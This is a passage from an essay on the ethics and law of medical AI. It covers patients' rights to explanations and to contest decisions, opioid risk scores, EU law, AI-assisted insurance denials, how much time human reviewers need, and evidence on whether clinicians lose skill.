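The "trust me" case also seems less clear if the patient has asked the doctor to choose. Some people who are very ill want this, and a doctor who insisted on a discussion would override their wishes. So patients are owed the chance to hear reasons, but they can decline it. The same could apply to AI. A patient may tell her doctor to follow the software, provided she understands that she is doing this and knows roughly what the software is designed to achieve.

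The comparison with human doctors is more favourable to AI on matters of fact. Most patients cannot check a claim that a drug prevents strokes, whether it comes from a doctor or an AI system. If similar institutions backed a well-tested system, patients could rely on it as they rely on doctors. But no institution can check whether a recommendation fits a particular patient's values.

### The right to contest

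Getting reasons is of limited use to a patient who cannot act on them. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have a right to contest a diagnosis made with AI. (Søren Holm is not the Holm who defends the Explanation View.) They think this right requires disclosure of four things:

- what data about the patient the system used;
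- how the system may be biased;
- how well it performs;
- how the work was divided between the system and health professionals.

These disclosures are possible even for an opaque system, as are the institutional explanations that Theunissen and Browning recommend for doctors. The main addition to those explanations is the patient's own data.

Patients could use some of the four kinds of information more easily than others. A patient can spot a wrong allergy on a list of inputs, or object that no doctor looked at the scan. Performance figures are harder to use. A patient who learns that a system finds 95% of abnormalities can't tell whether it missed theirs, but could give the figure to another doctor and ask for a second look. Bias is the hardest to check because a patient sees only one score, and in the Obermeyer case even doctors had too few patients to detect it. A right to contest individual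 decisions therefore can't replace tests by developers and hospitals.

### Opioid risk scores and epistemic injustice

Patients can lose treatment because of a risk score they can't contest. NarxCare, a commercial product, calculates such scores from a state's records of prescriptions for controlled drugs. American doctors and pharmacists use them when deciding whether to supply opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. In 2021, the journalist Maia Szalavitz described in Wired a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, whose doctor stopped treating her because of her score. The woman eventually worked out that the software had probably counted drugs that vets had prescribed for her dogs. She could have explained this quickly if someone had shown her the list and believed her.

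The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi uses NarxCare as an example of epistemic injustice, which Miranda Fricker defined as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". Pozzi sees a risk of two forms. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker less credit than they deserve because of a prejudice. A doctor may do this by believing the NarxCare score over the patient's account of her pain. In hermeneutical injustice, some people have had too little part in shaping the ideas that others use to understand them. The software may come to define what a risky patient is, though neither doctors nor patients helped write the definition.

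Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, replies that critics often assume such injustice but seldom demonstrate it. On Fricker's account, the injustice occurs only when prejudice lowers the patient's credibility. Automation bias can make a doctor trust the score too much, but it is not a prejudice against the patient. Discounting what someone says is also sometimes correct. Airline passengers care a great deal about landing safely, but a pilot does them no injustice by ignoring their advice on how to land. If a score predicted addiction better than patients and doctors could, giving it more weight than their opinions might not be an injustice either.

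Hummel does not think NarxCare is such a score. He cites researchers who say it lacks the evidence to justify wide use and gives inflated scores to marginalised patients. In one validation study of a related measure, the patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Since these patients knew something relevant that the score missed, he accepts that NarxCare involves epistemic injustice.

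This verdict seems right, but it doesn't quite fit Hummel's own test. An inaccurate score shows that patients deserved to be believed more than they were, but it doesn't show that prejudice was the reason. His conclusion needs a broader kind of injustice, which an institution can commit even if no individual is prejudiced. He mentions such accounts but says that they need evidence too. It may be simpler to say that a system wrongs people in severe pain if it disbelieves them and gives them no way to correct it, whatever philosophers call that wrong.

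Accuracy also matters less than Hummel suggests if the score measures something other than what the patient reports. A tool that predicted overdoses perfectly would still not measure a patient's pain, and her own report would remain the best evidence of it. A doctor would need to know both her overdose risk and her pain to decide whether to prescribe. Hummel recognises part of this problem. He separates the choice of what a tool should aim at from how well it achieves that aim, and he accepts that a score could make "prescribe less" the goal without anyone having chosen it.

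He also concedes that a demand for evidence can be unjust. People with fibromyalgia have persistent pain that standard tests don't detect, so someone who accepts only test results as evidence will never conclude that doctors were wrong to disbelieve these patients. The burden of proof should therefore fall on those who sell and buy the score, who, unlike patients, have the data to compare it with what happened to patients.

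### Does European law give patients an explanation?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must provide these explanations to a person who requests them if the decision has legal effects or affects that person similarly seriously, and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

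Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and most AI medical devices count as high-risk through device law instead. If a radiologist using an AI system to read CT scans misses a patient's cancer, the patient would therefore normally have no claim under Article 86.

Annex III does include some systems used in healthcare: those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, those that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, and those that sort emergency patients by urgency. If a sorting system put a patient at the back of the queue, the patient could ask the hospital what part the system played in that decision. Patients probably can't rely on Article 86 until the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027.

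Patients may have more success with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used their data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

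This rule will often not apply when a doctor is involved in a medical decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose staff nearly always followed a triage score. Patients would then get an explanation only where doctors had stopped checking, and not where a doctor had considered the output and made a mistake, which would be an odd result. National rules on informed consent fill some of this gap because they require doctors to discuss treatments whether or not software is involved.

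### The test of coverage denials

Refusals by insurers test all these rights in practice. The patient did not choose the software, may not know about it, and has a financial conflict with the insurer that uses it.

The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool from a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing them with earlier patients. In 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth. According to the complaint, 91-year-old Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle, and the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days although he was still very weak. His family paid for his care until he died the next year. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

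Even an accurate prediction would be a poor reason for an insurer to stop paying for care. If a tool predicts 19 days because that is the median for similar patients, about half of them need longer. A patient who still can't stand on day 19 is in that half, and the patient and family can check this better than the insurer can. The agency that runs Medicare told insurers in 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending such care.

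The plaintiffs allege that the tool is wrong more than 90% of the time, because patients win more than nine in ten appeals. But won appeals don't establish the tool's overall error rate. People appeal when they have a strong case, so the denials that nobody appealed may have been wrong less often. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has broader figures for all requests to approve care in advance under Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won about 82% of those appeals. At those rates, out of 10,000 denials, about 980 would be reversed and 8,800 never challenged. If a quarter of the unchallenged denials were also wrong (an invented share), 2,200 patients would have gone without care that the insurer should have covered, despite having the right to appeal.

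In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law displaces them. He let the breach-of-contract claims continue because the policy documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The court therefore has to answer the last of Ploug and Holm's four questions, how the company divided the work between people and software. The families had to sue to find out, although UnitedHealth could have told them in one sentence of the denial letter.

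California's SB 1120, a law that took effect in January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to review requests for care, but not to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances rather than rely solely on data about groups.

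SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. The law's protection also depends on what the licensed professional does, because a doctor could satisfy a rule about who decides by signing a refusal without anyone having looked at the patient's record. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said its system, which was not an advanced form of AI, sped up payment for routine tests.

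A patient who wants to challenge such a denial needs to know what facts the insurer used, whether software recommended the refusal, who reviewed it and what the reviewer thought was missing. A daughter who reads in the denial letter that her father "can walk 50 metres unaided" can reply that he can't and ask his therapist to confirm it. If she reads only that further care is "not medically necessary", she has no specific claim to dispute.

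## What do people need in order to keep checking well?

People who check AI output need enough time, access to the evidence and the freedom to disagree. By one disputed estimate, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and nobody could check a claim that quickly. Checkers also need to keep the skills that let them notice a mistake, and using AI every day might weaken those skills.

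### How much time does checking take?

In an invented example, a hospital's AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a week, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each recommendation needs 50 hours, which is more than a full-time job. If the reviewer catches 16% of the errors, about the share of hallucinations that junior clinicians found in the npj Digital Medicine study, 42 wrong recommendations get through. If the reviewer catches 60% in the same 50 paid hours, 20 get through.

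A reviewer can also harm patients by rejecting good advice. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 50 errors but overturns 3% of the 950 correct recommendations spares 30 patients bad advice and deprives about 28 of good advice.

The hospital could save time by reviewing only high-risk cases. Suppose it can pick out 200 recommendations that contain 30 of the 50 errors.

| What the reviewer checks | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
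| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000, catching 16% | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| All 1,000, catching 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 200 at random, catching 60% | 10 | 6 | 44 |
| The 200 high-risk cases, catching 60% | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| The same 200 at 15 minutes each, catching 90% | 50 | 27 | 23 |

The approach in the last row leaves slightly more errors than a 60% review of everything, but only 3 are in high-risk cases, compared with 12. It is the better use of 50 hours if an error in a high-risk case is more than about 1.3 times as bad as one elsewhere. The 90% figure is optimistic, given how the physicians in Pakistan did with 12.5 minutes per case.

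To pick the 200 cases, the hospital has to know in advance which errors would do the most damage and where errors are most likely. The type of decision often makes the potential damage clear. For example, a wrong dose of anticoagulant is worse than a wrong dose of vitamin D. To know where errors are most likely, the hospital needs a record of past errors. It also needs to keep checking some of the other 800 cases. Checking a random 40 a week would take two hours, and at a 60% catch rate the hospital would find about eight errors in three months. If it found 20, it would know that its sorting no longer worked.

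A Swedish trial of breast screening shows that this kind of sorting can work. The AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, while they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. To check whether the sorting was missing dangerous cases, the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds and found that they were no more common with AI.

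Such savings are easy to lose. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates the effect of replacing one of the two radiologists with AI if the share of women called back for more tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%. The extra work would come to about 4.6 person-years, more than the replacement saved.

### Access, overruling and independence

A reviewer also needs the evidence behind the output. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, argue that clinicians need the original images and enough information to challenge a result, rather than an unexplained yes or no. Reviewers must be able to open this evidence quickly. If it takes two minutes to open an old scan in another program, a reviewer with three minutes has one minute left to look at it.

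Santangelo and colleagues add that a right to override means little if staffing, time pressure or screen design makes critical review unrealistic. The hierarchy on the ward may also decide whose judgement prevails when a midwife and an algorithm disagree about a baby's heart trace.

Informal penalties can also discourage people from overruling a system. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker of Brunel University asks readers to imagine an expert who made a mistake and has to defend overruling an AI decision. Agreeing with the AI may seem less risky. Paperwork can have the same effect. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a four-minute form, a tired doctor has a reason to accept. Asking for one sentence of explanation for either choice would remove that difference.

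How often a reviewer overrules the system is a poor measure of their work unless managers also look at outcomes. Suppose two reviewers each reject 50 of the 1,000 recommendations. One rejects 30 wrong ones and 20 right ones, while the other rejects 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones. They have the same override rate, but the second does far more harm than good. Setting a target for agreement with the system would be worse, because it would penalize reviewers for finding errors.

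Reviewers also need to be independent of anyone who gains when they approve a decision. An insurer's doctor whose bonus depends on how many refusals they process lacks that independence, and so, to a lesser extent, does a department head who persuaded the hospital to buy the tool. Complete outsiders are independent but don't know the ward or its patients. A reasonable compromise is for clinicians on the ward to do the daily checks and for someone who reports to the hospital's patient safety office to recheck a sample.

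### Feedback and error reports

People can't improve at checking if they never learn which of their checks were right. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, gives doctors unusually good feedback. They remove suspicious growths, and a laboratory reports whether the growths were adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a programme at her unit at Stanford that tells each doctor how often they find adenomas and how long they spend looking, and helps those with low detection rates improve.

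Even this feedback is incomplete, because missed adenomas never reach the laboratory. The unit has to infer misses from a low detection rate, which takes many patients. To have an 80% chance of noticing that one doctor's rate had fallen from 28% to 22%, it would need about 820 colonoscopies from before the fall and 820 from after it.

Hospitals can also learn from errors that clinicians catch, if someone reports them. A doctor who notices that a tool has recommended a drug to a patient who is allergic to it will usually correct the error without reporting it. That patient is unharmed, but a colleague may miss the same error the next day. If the reviewer in the example reports all 30 errors caught in a week, and 20 of them involve patients with poor kidney function, the developer can look for a single fault behind those 20.

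Santangelo and colleagues include incident reporting in their seven requirements for institutions. They also want contracts to specify who must notify whom about incidents and who has access to the system's logs. A useful report has to identify the model, the time and the data the system used, because the version that made the mistake may be gone a week later. Xie and colleagues suggest measuring how often this information is available for review, and how long the documentation takes, since a long form will discourage reports.

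Hospitals should not treat the number of reports as an error rate. A ward that reports 30 errors may have a worse tool than a ward that reports three, or it may have better reviewers. Punishing the ward with more reports would discourage staff from reporting errors.

### Did Polish doctors get worse at finding adenomas?

The best-known evidence that doctors may lose skill is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used it for some patients and not for others, depending on the examination date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

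According to Zhou's summary, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience was not the reason for the fall.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time and contributed to the fall in detection. Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed. However, one difference she lists is that the later group included more men, who had 1.78 times the odds of having an adenoma found. That should have raised detection a little, which makes the fall harder to attribute to differences between the patients.

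A heavier workload is a better rival explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes in the Science Media Centre's collection that the number of colonoscopies, counting those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without AI. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this explanation.

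Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed a habit. Another study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking growths, perhaps because they wait for the marks instead of searching. A doctor with this habit might keep it on days without AI, but could probably drop it faster than relearn a lost skill.

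It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half in either direction. The researchers did not count sessile serrated lesions, another growth that can lead to cancer. They have since agreed that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

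If the effect is real, trials may also have overstated the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors in the groups without AI may have done worse than usual because they used AI on other days. If that lowered their rate by 3 percentage points (an invented figure), the real benefit of AI would be 5 points, not 8. Zhou says this suggestion is hard to support without examining how each trial worked.

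### Later evidence on loss of skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

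The table compares the two studies. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means doctors found less after they started using AI.

| | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

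The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose as a group, but their odds ratio is close to 1. The rate rose partly because the weaker members contributed fewer patients. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates.

These results are reassuring, but they don't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The same doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have paid little attention to the marks and had little chance to come to depend on them. Also, the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But most hospitals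 that buy these systems intend to keep using them, so their doctors might not regain the skill.

A third study followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss of skill.

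Sánchez reasonably classifies loss of skill as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from designs open to other explanations. But of the nine main studies in the review, only the Polish one tested doctors without AI after they had used it, so the classification doesn't take account of the Norwegian trial.

The effect probably also depends on what the AI system does. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound in a laboratory model while an AI system showed them the path an expert would take. They did better than a control group even in tests without the guidance. The trainees still made every stitch themselves, whereas a system that marks adenomas takes over part of the search.

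### What should training contain, and who should provide it?

People who have not yet learned the skill may be most at risk. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, which is about ultrasound, warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never learn to tell when it is wrong. The paper acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that sonographers have lost skills. Still, trainees need to learn what a normal scan looks like before they can judge whether a system has misread one.

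In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at one task is not always harmful. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths may have more left for inspecting hidden folds of the bowel. They think losing practice becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or misleading. They therefore want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with the system switched off.

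If the system really helps, doctors will miss more adenomas when it is switched off. At the rates in the 44 trials, they would find an adenoma in about eight fewer of every 100 patients they examined without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues would also accept simulation, which avoids this problem. A hospital could show doctors recorded colonoscopies in which the growths are already known, and tell them at once what they had missed. This would measure their skill without waiting for 820 patients, although it wouldn't test how well they handle the camera.

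Radiologists can keep practising their own skill in daily work by reading CT scans before they see the AI marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on finding small growths in the lungs, estimates that reading in this order adds about 78 seconds per scan compared with reading without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. That would come to almost 22 hours over 1,000 scans. Showing the marks from the start took no longer than reading without AI, but radiologists can't then ignore what they have seen.

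Doctors need to learn about the particular tool as well. Santangelo and colleagues say that they should be able to:

- identify what the system is for, and recognise a patient unlike those it learned from;
- understand its performance figures and its uncertainty;
- spot an implausible output;
- explain the system's role to patients;
- record why they followed or overrode it, and report incidents.

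This is a good list of what doctors should know, but wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in Pakistan. Training should therefore include practice on cases with planted errors, and doctors should see the right answers afterward. Some cases should have correct advice, so that doctors don't learn to reject everything.

Santangelo and colleagues want institutions to share responsibility for training rather than leave it all to individual clinicians. No single institution can do all of it well. Medical schools and professional societies are best placed to teach unaided skills and basic statistics, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has already published a curriculum on using AI. The developer knows the tool's faults best but also wants people to use it, so it should supply the facts and let the hospital run the course, where the hospital can add errors its own staff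 have reported.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" for control that is good enough to preserve people's agency and responsibility, which takes more than having someone in the process who could press a button. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) applies to medicine an earlier account by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They extended a theory of how individuals control their own actions to groups of people who use technology together, and their account sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

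The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Loss of skill threatens this condition. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided may accept full responsibility for a colonoscopy but be unable to tell what the system has missed.

The "tracking" condition requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons of the relevant people change. The stroke tool with a fixed cut-off does not meet this condition on its own, because its recommendation stays the same however much the woman with atrial fibrillation fears a bleed. But the condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the people, and the arrangement can still meet it if her doctor asks what she fears, listens and is free to overrule the tool.

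Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use this condition to argue that control depends on justice. Patients and clinicians need control over medical AI to remain moral agents, and they have that control only if the system responds to their reasons. It can't respond to reasons that nobody hears or believes. Who gets heard often depends on power, as it did for the woman whose risk score apparently included her dogs' prescriptions. So hospitals and developers can't secure human control without addressing inequalities of power. Clinicians can go unheard too. A nurse may notice that a sepsis alarm always fails on one type of patient, but this evidence makes no difference if the people who manage the alarm ignore nurses.

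The paper calls epistemic justice an "important enabler" of control in one place and says control "requires" it in another. The weaker claim is easy to accept, but the stronger one is true only if "justice" means more than the absence of prejudice, because patients can go unheard without any prejudice against them. For example, a sympathetic doctor with four minutes per appointment may never ask about bleeding. Control fails in that case too, and the remedy is a longer appointment.

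The tracking condition faces a harder problem when people's reasons conflict. The nurses on a ward may want fewer alarms, while a patient's family wants every possible case caught, and no threshold can satisfy both. The condition ideally includes everyone's relevant reasons, but it does not by itself settle whose should prevail. A patient's values should usually count most in decisions about their own treatment. When an alarm affects a whole ward, someone has to choose a compromise and explain it.

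Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also warn that superficial participation can backfire and even become a subtle form of exploitation. A hospital might invite patients to a meeting about a new tool, collect their views and change nothing. To guard against this, it could record each objection from patients and staff and its response. If after a year no objection has changed a threshold, a screen or a decision to buy, the hospital has good reason to suspect that nobody with power was listening.
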